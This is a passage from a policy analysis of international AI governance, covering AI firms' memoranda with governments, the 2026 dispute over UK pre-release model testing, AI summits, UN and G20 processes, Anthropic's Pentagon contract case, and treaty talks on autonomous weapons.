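| Microsoft and Singapore | June 2026 | MoU | Shared expertise | Work on ways to test the most advanced models |
| Anthropic and Singapore | October 2026 | MoU | No sum announced; help with skills and small businesses | Exchanges on testing standards and incident response |
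| OpenAI and Chile | November 2026 | Non-binding MoU | Training and help for start-ups, but no investment or purchases | None beyond teaching officials to use AI safely |

Chile's memorandum with OpenAI is almost entirely about training and adoption. The two sides will explore using AI for the science ministry's paperwork, train civil servants and offer technical advice to start-ups. A joint team will set the goals later. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the document contains no commitment to invest or buy. Chile already had an AI plan with 177 actions across 14 ministries, so the government could have arranged most of this without the memorandum.

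The agreement with OpenAI did bring Chile prestige. The science minister, Ximena Lincolao, said that Chile was the first Latin American country to collaborate with the company so directly, according to Cooperativa's *Lincolao firmó acuerdo con CEO de OpenAI para incorporar IA* (2026). Governments signed investment treaties partly to keep up with their rivals, and Lincolao's remark suggests that similar competition may help AI companies. But it is only one remark, and nobody has yet tested the idea on AI agreements as Elkins and colleagues did on investment treaties.

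Anthropic's memorandum with Singapore has more content. The company signed it with the Ministry of Digital Development and Information on 14 October 2026 and promised technical exchanges to evaluate its models for safety and security, according to Koh's *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (2026). Telecompaper's *Anthropic opens Singapore office and agrees AI cooperation with govt* reports that the exchanges are to cover testing standards and incident response, which CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* (2026) also lists as part of the agreement. The rest of the memorandum is commercial or educational, and the signing coincided with the opening of the company's local office. Neither the investment nor the number of jobs was disclosed, according to Constantin's *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI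 safety MOU* (2026).

Four months earlier, Singapore had reached a similar agreement with Microsoft. The two sides agreed to look for ways to test the most advanced ("frontier") AI models and to share practices and governance frameworks (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). At the time, officials were worried about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which could find thousands of serious software flaws without human help. Microsoft and the government's media and technology agency said they were working together because AI was moving too fast for any single organisation to manage alone (CNA, 2026, *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership*).

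### How much of this is a norm

Only the terms on testing, incident response and limits on use in these agreements could become norms, because they prescribe how a developer or a government should behave. Training courses, cheap access and start-up funds may still earn a company goodwill for a norm it proposes later.

Five of the seven agreements include work on testing or safety research, and all five are with Britain or Singapore, which both have their own institutes for testing AI. Anthropic's October 2025 agreement with Japan's AI Safety Institute fits this pattern. Rwanda and Chile have no comparable body, and the companies announced no testing commitments there. Seven agreements are too few to prove a rule, but the likely explanation is that a government with skilled testers knows what to ask for, and a company benefits from their work.

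None of the seven agreements, as announced, limits what a government may do with the technology. Such limits come from the companies' general customer terms, which are company policy. Anthropic's memoranda with civilian ministries contain nothing as contentious as the limits it insisted on in its dealings with the Pentagon, which led to a dispute that reached the courts.

Governments proposed testing before release at a summit in Britain in 2023, and the companies agreed to it. The companies' later memoranda usefully include this norm in new agreements, but that makes the companies adopters of a state-led norm more than promoters of their own. "Democratic AI", the part of the OpenAI programme that most resembles a norm of its own, does not appear as an obligation in the Chilean memorandum.

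### Washington's export programme

OpenAI has coordinated its programme of agreements with the US government from the start, so the agreements are not purely firm-led. The government then began its own campaign in July 2025, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete packages of American AI, from chips and data centres to models, security measures and applications. The order aimed to extend American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on technology from American adversaries. Groups of companies would propose packages and name the countries or regions they wanted to sell to, and the government would support the chosen packages with loans, loan guarantees and other tools.

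OpenAI describes itself as an "anchor partner" in the Commerce Department's scheme, now called the American SI Exports Program, and says the programme supported the agreement with Chile. That support makes the Chilean case hard to classify, because OpenAI itself proposed the partnership, sent its chief executive to the conference where Lincolao signed, and would supply the training.

Washington's backing has advantages for a government considering a company's offer. Washington can add financing and diplomatic attention that no company has, and it can promise things a company cannot, such as a licence to import advanced chips. But Washington can also withdraw the offer, and an agreement with an American company cannot protect a country against that. Earlier in 2026, according to Bloomberg, Washington stopped Anthropic from offering its newest models to anyone without American citizenship.

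During the encryption disputes of the 1990s, American companies lobbied their own government against the rule that its envoy was promoting abroad. The companies and Washington now broadly agree that they want foreign governments to adopt American systems. So the export programme gives little evidence about whether a firm can spread a rule that its home government opposes or ignores.

### The testing dispute of September 2026

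The British government set up its AI Security Institute in November 2023, under the name AI Safety Institute, and leading companies let it examine new models before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute found dozens of vulnerabilities in these tests. Ten other countries set up similar bodies, often with British help, and several use the institute's open-source testing software. But the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it relies on companies' goodwill, whereas inspectors who visit chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention can rely on a treaty and national laws.

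On 9 September 2026, news broke that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model, Mythos 5.1, to the UK's AI safety testing body. This was the first time the body had not evaluated an Anthropic model before its release, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). British officials and experts worried that only the US government would now review the most advanced models, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026), while the Trump administration's own security framework was drawing complaints about secrecy.

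For two weeks, withholding new models from the UK AI Security Institute looked like a company's choice. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September.

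A senior American official gave two reasons. The first was that the developers are American companies, and the official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, which Kelly also reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The second was that Washington wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. The second reason is partly convincing, because a model that finds software flaws can help attackers as easily as defenders. But the same risk gives Britain a reason to want early access.

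The evidence suggests that the US government is the main cause of the gap, including for Mythos 5.1. When Anthropic announced that model, it limited access to a set of American organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners. Anthropic may have had other reasons for the limit, but it declined to comment to Politico.

The institute regained access in October, and on the 12th the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that it would keep testing the most powerful models before release. He had lobbied for the change, according to the Telegraph, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. Stan reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026) that Narayan was "very confident" of testing the latest models, but warned that a country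 relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the first news of the reversal. Counted from the first report about Mythos 5.1, it lasted more than a month.

On 3 December the government told Parliament that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). It was answering a Conservative member who had asked whether ministers had discussed with Washington Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. The minister did not mention Mythos 5.1. His answer supports the view that the arrangement has resumed, but it does not show that the institute ever examined the model that started the dispute, or that it now sees every model.

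The testing norm had survived two changes of British prime minister and a change of party in both countries. It failed when Washington intervened, and was restored after a British minister lobbied Washington directly. Each government's decision mattered more than the companies' own commitment. The episode did not end testing before release, because Washington wanted to test first and had already persuaded Google, Microsoft and xAI to accept American reviews. Both governments accept that someone should test the models, but they disagree about who should do it and in what order.

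The parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, listed the lack of a legal power to obtain models among ten gaps in British policy. It warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. A law would help only to a limited extent because, as the committee notes, American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling in Britain, but an American company under instructions from the White House would probably delay its British release rather than defy them.

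### The AI summits

Governments had meanwhile been working together on the same questions, in a series of summits that began with Britain's.

| Summit | Main text | Who accepted it | American position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | 28 countries, including China, and the EU | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement on AI safety, including severe risks | 27 countries, without China, and the EU | Signed |
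| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China and India | Refused, as did Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on spreading the benefits of AI | 88 countries and organisations, including China and Britain | Signed |

None of these texts is binding. The two-day Bletchley meeting produced a declaration that the United States and China both accepted. Agreement was quick because the signatories committed to little, promising mainly to identify risks together and cooperate on policies. The separate plan for testing before release had far fewer supporters, and China was not among them.

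Sixteen companies signed the summit series' most specific commitments in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks that set out which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. A multilateral forum prompted this self-regulation, and several American states have since passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish a framework.

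The summits then moved away from safety. In Paris the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, and RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* concluded that the appetite for significant regulation seemed to have waned. In New Delhi the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said that "we totally reject global governance of AI". The United States still signed the declaration, which it could do because the text was voluntary and focused on access and development.

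Chile, Kenya, Rwanda and Singapore all signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts before they signed anything with OpenAI or Anthropic, so their officials came to the bilateral talks already committed in general terms to safe AI. That may have made the safety clauses easier to write in Singapore, but the Chilean agreement has none.

### The United Nations and China

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two permanent processes on AI by consensus. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, much as the UN's climate panel does, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets all governments discuss the subject each year with companies and campaigners. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

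The first dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the panel presented its first assessment there. Governments from 170 countries attended, according to *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026). Finlay wrote it with Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister. Finlay runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI companies together with researchers and campaigners. The two led the dialogue's work on safe AI and want developers to submit new systems to independent tests against agreed thresholds, publish their safety protocols and report incidents. The meeting ended with a non-binding summary by its chairs, and the next session is due in May 2027.

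The dialogue's earliest result may be modest. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora complain that scientists and diplomats still work separately, and they want a formal way for the panel's evidence to reach the talks. They also ask the UN to build a common baseline from existing material, including the Seoul commitments and engineers' technical standards. As with the OECD's model tax treaty, governments would start from a shared text and adapt it at home.

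China supports a larger role for international bodies and wants to establish one itself. President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. China's proposals stress equal rights for developing countries and help building their capacity, which appeals to governments that feel excluded from the American-led work on safety. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions by consensus, an American one on safe AI in March and a Chinese one on capacity-building in July. Each had more than 120 sponsors, and many governments evidently sponsored both.

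*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that existing forums are unlikely to produce much in normal conditions. International bodies lack enforcement power, and governments disagree radically about how important AI will be, so they bring different budgets to the talks and accept different trade-offs. The paper argues that a crisis could make coordination possible, and recommends preparing for one. The Bhopal disaster and Iraq's gas attacks had this effect on rules for chemicals, but people had drafted or discussed those rules for years beforehand, which supports the advice to prepare.

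### The G20 and Britain's guardrails

Britain now hopes to pursue AI safety through the G20, whose members include the United States and China. The government said in its December answer that the prime minister had called for international agreement on four guardrails to keep AI safe, and would put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the group in 2027. The AI Security Institute was also due to publish details of new international technical standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, under the American presidency. When ministers answered, that meeting had not yet taken place and the G20 had not agreed on the guardrails.

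The G20 has adopted technology norms quickly when others had already settled the substance. In 2015 it extended the American-Chinese promise on commercial espionage to its other members, and in 2019 it endorsed AI principles that drew on a text the OECD had adopted a month earlier. AI guardrails would be harder to agree on because they would restrict the companies that Washington and Beijing each want to win.

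Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, sees the presidency as a chance to agree on guardrails against losing control of increasingly powerful AI, but thinks Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. These are critical states in Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, because a limit on frontier development that neither accepted would not affect most frontier developers. The House of Commons committee has gone further than the government by calling for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027. Given how long the chemical weapons talks took, a non-binding statement is more realistic for a single year.

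Britain has an asset in these talks that most middle-sized countries lack. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute could act as an honest broker because neither AI superpower runs it. The September dispute weakens that claim a little, since a broker that needs one superpower's permission for access is not fully independent of it.

### Whether small states should negotiate together

The main argument for governments acting together is that it gives them more bargaining power. Suppose that accepting independent tests would cost a company 5, and that each of ten small countries is worth 2 to it in profit. If one country demands tests, the company would rather leave and lose 2 than comply and lose 5, and it can refuse each country that negotiates separately for the same reason. If all ten demand the same tests and one set satisfies them all, leaving would cost the company 20, so it complies.

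Testing is also expensive, and its results are easy to share. A country with a few hundred AI specialists cannot examine every new model, but it can use the findings of an institute that does, so ten small institutes repeating each other's work would waste scarce specialists. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora add that poorer governments often cannot afford to take part in the talks, and propose a trust fund like the one that pays for participation in the UN climate panel. They also suggest that small groups of countries run joint trials in which regulators test how their different systems work together.

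Separate deals can give governments help that a multilateral forum cannot. The UN dialogue has no engineers to lend and no model to open for inspection, whereas Anthropic and Microsoft can send people to Singapore. Osborne defends the OpenAI programme by arguing that a single package would suit nobody, which is true of some of what it offers. Estonia wanted AI in its schools, while the United Arab Emirates wanted data centres. Separate talks are also much faster. Singapore signed with two companies in the four months after June 2026, while the UN took eleven months to get from a resolution to a first discussion.

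Small states that act together must also stay united, which CARICOM's members could not do over investment. A company can give one country a reason to negotiate alone by offering it free subscriptions or a data centre. The terms already differ widely. Malta obtained free access to the paid version of ChatGPT for its citizens, Abu Dhabi signed four deals with OpenAI in November covering permits and investments, and Chile received training and advice. Governments that compared these terms might ask for better ones, but those with the best terms have no reason to help with the comparison.

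Several small states work through multilateral forums and also sign their own agreements with AI companies. Singapore and Rwanda led the writing of an *AI Playbook for Small States*, published in 2024 through a forum of small countries at the UN, and both later signed agreements with Anthropic. Combining the two approaches seems sensible if the shared text sets the conditions and the separate agreements provide access to AI, but it works badly if officials negotiate the agreements without referring to the text.

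The European Union's smaller members have the strongest version of this arrangement. Estonia, Greece, Malta and Slovakia have agreements with OpenAI, and they are also covered by the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models sold in the EU, evaluate them and fine developers. The Commission's enforcement powers began to apply in August 2026. They cover models already on the market, so they do not replace testing before release, but they do not depend on companies' voluntary cooperation, and a memorandum with a member state cannot waive them.

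## Military AI: contract terms, declarations and treaty talks

The main dispute in military AI is over limits on what governments may do with it. Companies' agreements with civilian ministries leave such limits out. Promoters of these limits are pursuing them in three ways at once. Anthropic wrote limits into its dealings with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The United States published a declaration that other states joined one by one. Members of an arms convention have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014.

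Autonomous weapons identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, according to the UN guidance cited in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). No treaty specifically bans them. Armies that use them must still obey the laws of war, for example by attacking only military targets, but a government can promise to use AI lawfully and still use autonomous weapons. The contract dispute in Washington is connected to the talks in Geneva because a treaty would change what counts as lawful for the states that join it.

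### Anthropic's terms and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Many of the dates below come from the appeals court's opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises.

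| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, orders officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gives him until 27 February to accept it |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products |
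| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that Claude is a significant supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The department orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| August | A federal court in California finds that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the main designation by 2 to 1 |
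| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Amodei did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. He argued that current models were too unreliable to choose targets alone, and that AI could combine data the government can legally buy into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The Pentagon replied that it did not intend to do either, and that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about who had the right to rule out these uses. The Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department can rewrite that directive at any time, whereas it would have needed Anthropic's consent to change a contract term.

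The two courts reached different results partly because they applied different laws. The deciding question in the California case was whether the government had punished Anthropic for what it said. The appeals court considered a 2018 law on procurement security and held that the department "had ample support" for treating continued use of Claude, by itself or its contractors, as a national security risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a risk. Judge Henderson dissented. The appeals ruling alone is enough to keep Claude out of the department's systems.

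Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, also objected, warning in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) of uncertainty for other contractors. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

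#### What the rival suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of Anthropic's deadline. It lets the department use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. The contract bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. xAI also accepted the "all lawful use" standard, and Google reportedly did so in April. Google's reported agreement includes wording against mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without human oversight, but gives the company no right to veto the government's lawful decisions.

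These contracts mention both subjects that Anthropic raised, so its refusal may have influenced their wording. But the limit on weapons in OpenAI's contract changes with the law, so it will loosen if the department relaxes its directive.

Competition between suppliers makes a stricter limit hard to sustain. Suppose a contract is worth 5 to each of four suppliers, and each values a firm limit on its use at 3. If all four insist on the limit, the customer has to accept it and each supplier gets 8. If one gives way, it can take all the business, worth 20, and the other three get nothing. Each supplier therefore gains by giving way, even if another already has. The example exaggerates, since the Pentagon was already using Claude on classified networks and had to bear the cost of replacing it. Still, antitrust law makes it risky for competing companies to refuse a customer together, while small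 states that want AI tests can bargain as a group.

The dispute also shows how quickly contract terms can be reopened. The Pentagon demanded new terms about seven months after awarding the contract, under the same administration. Even if Anthropic had won, the limits would have covered only one company's models in one country's armed forces.

### The American Political Declaration

A declaration can reach many governments, though it usually asks less of them. The US State Department published its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and a revised version that November, after consulting other governments. States that endorse it undertake to:

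- use legal reviews and other steps to keep military AI within the laws of war;
- have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, including weapons;
- give each system an explicit, well-defined purpose and test it throughout its life;
- document how they build systems, so that their own defence staff can audit them;
- train the people who use a system to understand its limits;
- build in safeguards, such as a way to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly.

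The declaration is not legally binding and bans nothing. It qualifies several commitments with the word "appropriate", much as the Pentagon's directive does. The November version dropped the February version's call for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that principle when they met in Lima in November 2024. China had not endorsed the declaration, so in this case direct talks reached a key state that a declaration open to all had not.

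About 30 states had joined by 1 November 2023, more than 45 by the end of that month, and 58 by late 2024. Support grew quickly at first, but the early supporters were mostly American allies, and growth slowed once like-minded states had signed, as it did with the Paris Call on cybersecurity. The total is seven short of a third of all states, where Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to reach its tipping point. Russia, China and India have not joined.

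Campaigners for a treaty suspected that Washington meant the declaration as a substitute for one. Their suspicion was partly fair, since the United States was resisting binding rules in Geneva at the same time. But some endorsing states wanted both a treaty and the declaration, including Austria, which was a leading supporter of a treaty and also led the declaration's working group on human oversight.

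The declaration has no secretariat, so keeping it active depends on the United States. Endorsing states met in Maryland in March 2024 and set up working groups. The Trump administration appears not to have renounced the declaration or recruited new states to it. Hegseth's order on contract language does not breach the declaration, which permits lawful uses. In his January 2026 AI strategy, however, he ranked moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfectly aligned systems, which is hard to reconcile with the declaration's emphasis on testing and oversight.

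### The summits at The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The Netherlands and South Korea convened the first summit on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, in the same week that Washington published its declaration. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) saw the summit as a sign that governments wanted to act. Two more summits followed, each producing a non-binding text.

| Summit | Text | States that endorsed it | United States | China |
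|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Twenty principles | 35 of the 85 countries present | No | No |

The United States and China both endorsed the first text because it called for little beyond continued discussion of responsible use. Later texts were more specific about human control, risk assessment and testing, and first China and then the United States declined to endorse them. The added detail cannot be the only reason, since the United States accepted the Seoul blueprint under President Biden but refused the Spanish text under President Trump, when its relations with European allies were worse.

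American support for the summits and the declaration did not survive a change of government. Hosts have to collect signatures again at each summit, so a government that has lost interest can stay off the next list without withdrawing from anything or announcing a change of policy.

### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people, before armies had brought such lasers into general use, but they have since found agreement much harder. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites the Guardian's reporting that the CCW has not passed a new law regulating weapons in 30 years, though a 2003 protocol deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

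The talks on autonomous weapons have moved through these stages:

1. In May 2014, 87 countries attended a first informal meeting of experts, according to The Verge Today's *What happened at the un killer robot debate*.
2. A formal Group of Governmental Experts began work in 2017 and agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019.
3. The review conference of December 2021 ended without progress. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and others had blocked any move towards binding measures.
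4. In 2023 the members told the experts to draft, by consensus, the elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding.
5. The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, according to a transcript published by the UN (2026).

The seventh review conference, from 16 to 20 November 2026, had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted one. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

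#### How the mandate shrank

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the draft through the week.

| Time | Proposal under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "negotiate" and "protocol" in square brackets beside weaker alternatives |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
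| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but the news agencies' accounts agree with his on the main points. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" to the end. The head of its delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

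Russia could block any text without arguing against it or offering an alternative, and unlike the majority, it was content to leave without an agreement. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Politico's reporting, in which a Brazilian diplomat said that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared going home with nothing. Each change brought the text closer to what Russia would tolerate, and Russia had no reason to make concessions in return.

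An objector can also use procedure to delay talks. Russia began the conference by disputing the agenda, and it kept out observers, including the European Union, so members held the talks informally to get round its veto. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, recorded that the convention's annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate.

Russia was not the only obstacle to a treaty. The United States proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines, and two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. When one state is willing to use its veto openly, others that dislike a treaty can keep quiet and avoid blame.

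The conference agreed on a two-year mandate under which the expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, saw it as an achievement, though perhaps an incomplete one. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. The new mandate concerns an instrument itself, not just its elements as in 2023. This is slow progress, and any member will be able to object again in 2028.

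### Voting in the General Assembly

Supporters of a treaty have also taken the subject to the UN General Assembly, as Australia did with the test ban treaty in 1996 to get around a veto. Austria and 43 co-sponsors put forward the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and 164 states supported it in committee. Support fell to 161 states in 2024 and 156 in 2025, then rose to 163 in October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The United States voted for the first resolution and against the one in 2025.

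The resolutions show publicly how few governments are opposed, which a consensus meeting conceals. They bring in states that have not joined the convention, since the Assembly has 193 members and the convention only 128. They also led to consultations in New York in May 2025, where no single state could stop the discussion. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* argues that some states accepted a long mandate in Geneva to keep the work from moving to New York.

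So far the Assembly has mostly pushed the Geneva talks to go faster. In its 2025 resolution, it asked the convention's members to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The Assembly could go further and adopt a treaty by vote, as it did with the arms trade treaty in April 2013, days after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus on it. It could also call its own negotiating conference, like the one that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

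Some of the 163 states would probably not sign a strong treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported that more than 70 states had said by August they were ready to negotiate on the experts' text, which is a more cautious measure of support.

### The landmine treaty: leaving the forum

The states that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines met the same obstacle in the same convention. In May 1996 its members tightened the rules on mines but could not agree on a ban. That October, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a treaty banning the mines. Canada led the process with a group of mostly middle-sized states, supported by campaign groups and the Red Cross.

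Two design choices made the deadline possible. Governments had to accept the aim of a complete ban before they could take full part, and the final conference, in Oslo, could decide by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for an exception for South Korea and a delay before some of the obligations applied. The others refused, the United States withdrew from the talks, and the conference adopted the text in September 1997.

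The treaty opened for signature 14 months after Axworthy's invitation and entered into force after 29 months, in March 1999, with 40 ratifications. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have lasted more than twelve years without producing a mandate to negotiate. This comparison slightly overstates the speed of the Ottawa process, because campaigners had been working on mines since 1992 and the convention's own talks had already clarified the issues. The experts' report of September 2026 could similarly clarify the issues for a new process on autonomous weapons.

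#### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

For a quarter of a century no state left the landmine treaty. Then five did within a few months.

| State | Gave notice | Left the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | June 2025 | December 2025 |
| Finland | July 2025 | January 2026 |
| Poland | August 2025 | February 2026 |

All five border Russia, which never joined and has laid mines on a large scale in Ukraine. The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states jointly recommended leaving in March 2025, and Finland announced its decision two weeks later. This sequence fits von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's finding that states are more likely to leave an organisation when others have left, although a shared threat explains it at least as well.

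Ukraine, a member of the Ottawa Convention banning anti-personnel mines, said in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. If a state gives notice to withdraw and is at war when the six-month notice period ends, its withdrawal takes effect only when the war is over. The drafters evidently foresaw that governments would want to leave during a war, when the rule matters most.

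About 160 states remain in the treaty, and members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, so it is still in much better condition than the declaration or the summits. Its weakness is that its founders, to move quickly, went ahead in 1997 without some powerful states. Members next to one of those states faced a greater risk than other members, and they left once they thought war was likely.

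A treaty on autonomous weapons made without Russia, China and the United States would expose its members to the same risk, perhaps sooner, because drones already dominate the fighting in Ukraine and manufacturers are making them more autonomous. Supporters answer that the landmine ban also influenced states that did not join it. The United States never joined the ban but used almost no anti-personnel mines after 1991, though it supplied some to Ukraine in 2024.

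Checking compliance would also be harder. Inspectors can recognise a mine in a warehouse or, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, compare a factory with its records. But a drone that needs a human to approve each strike may differ only in a software setting from one that does not.
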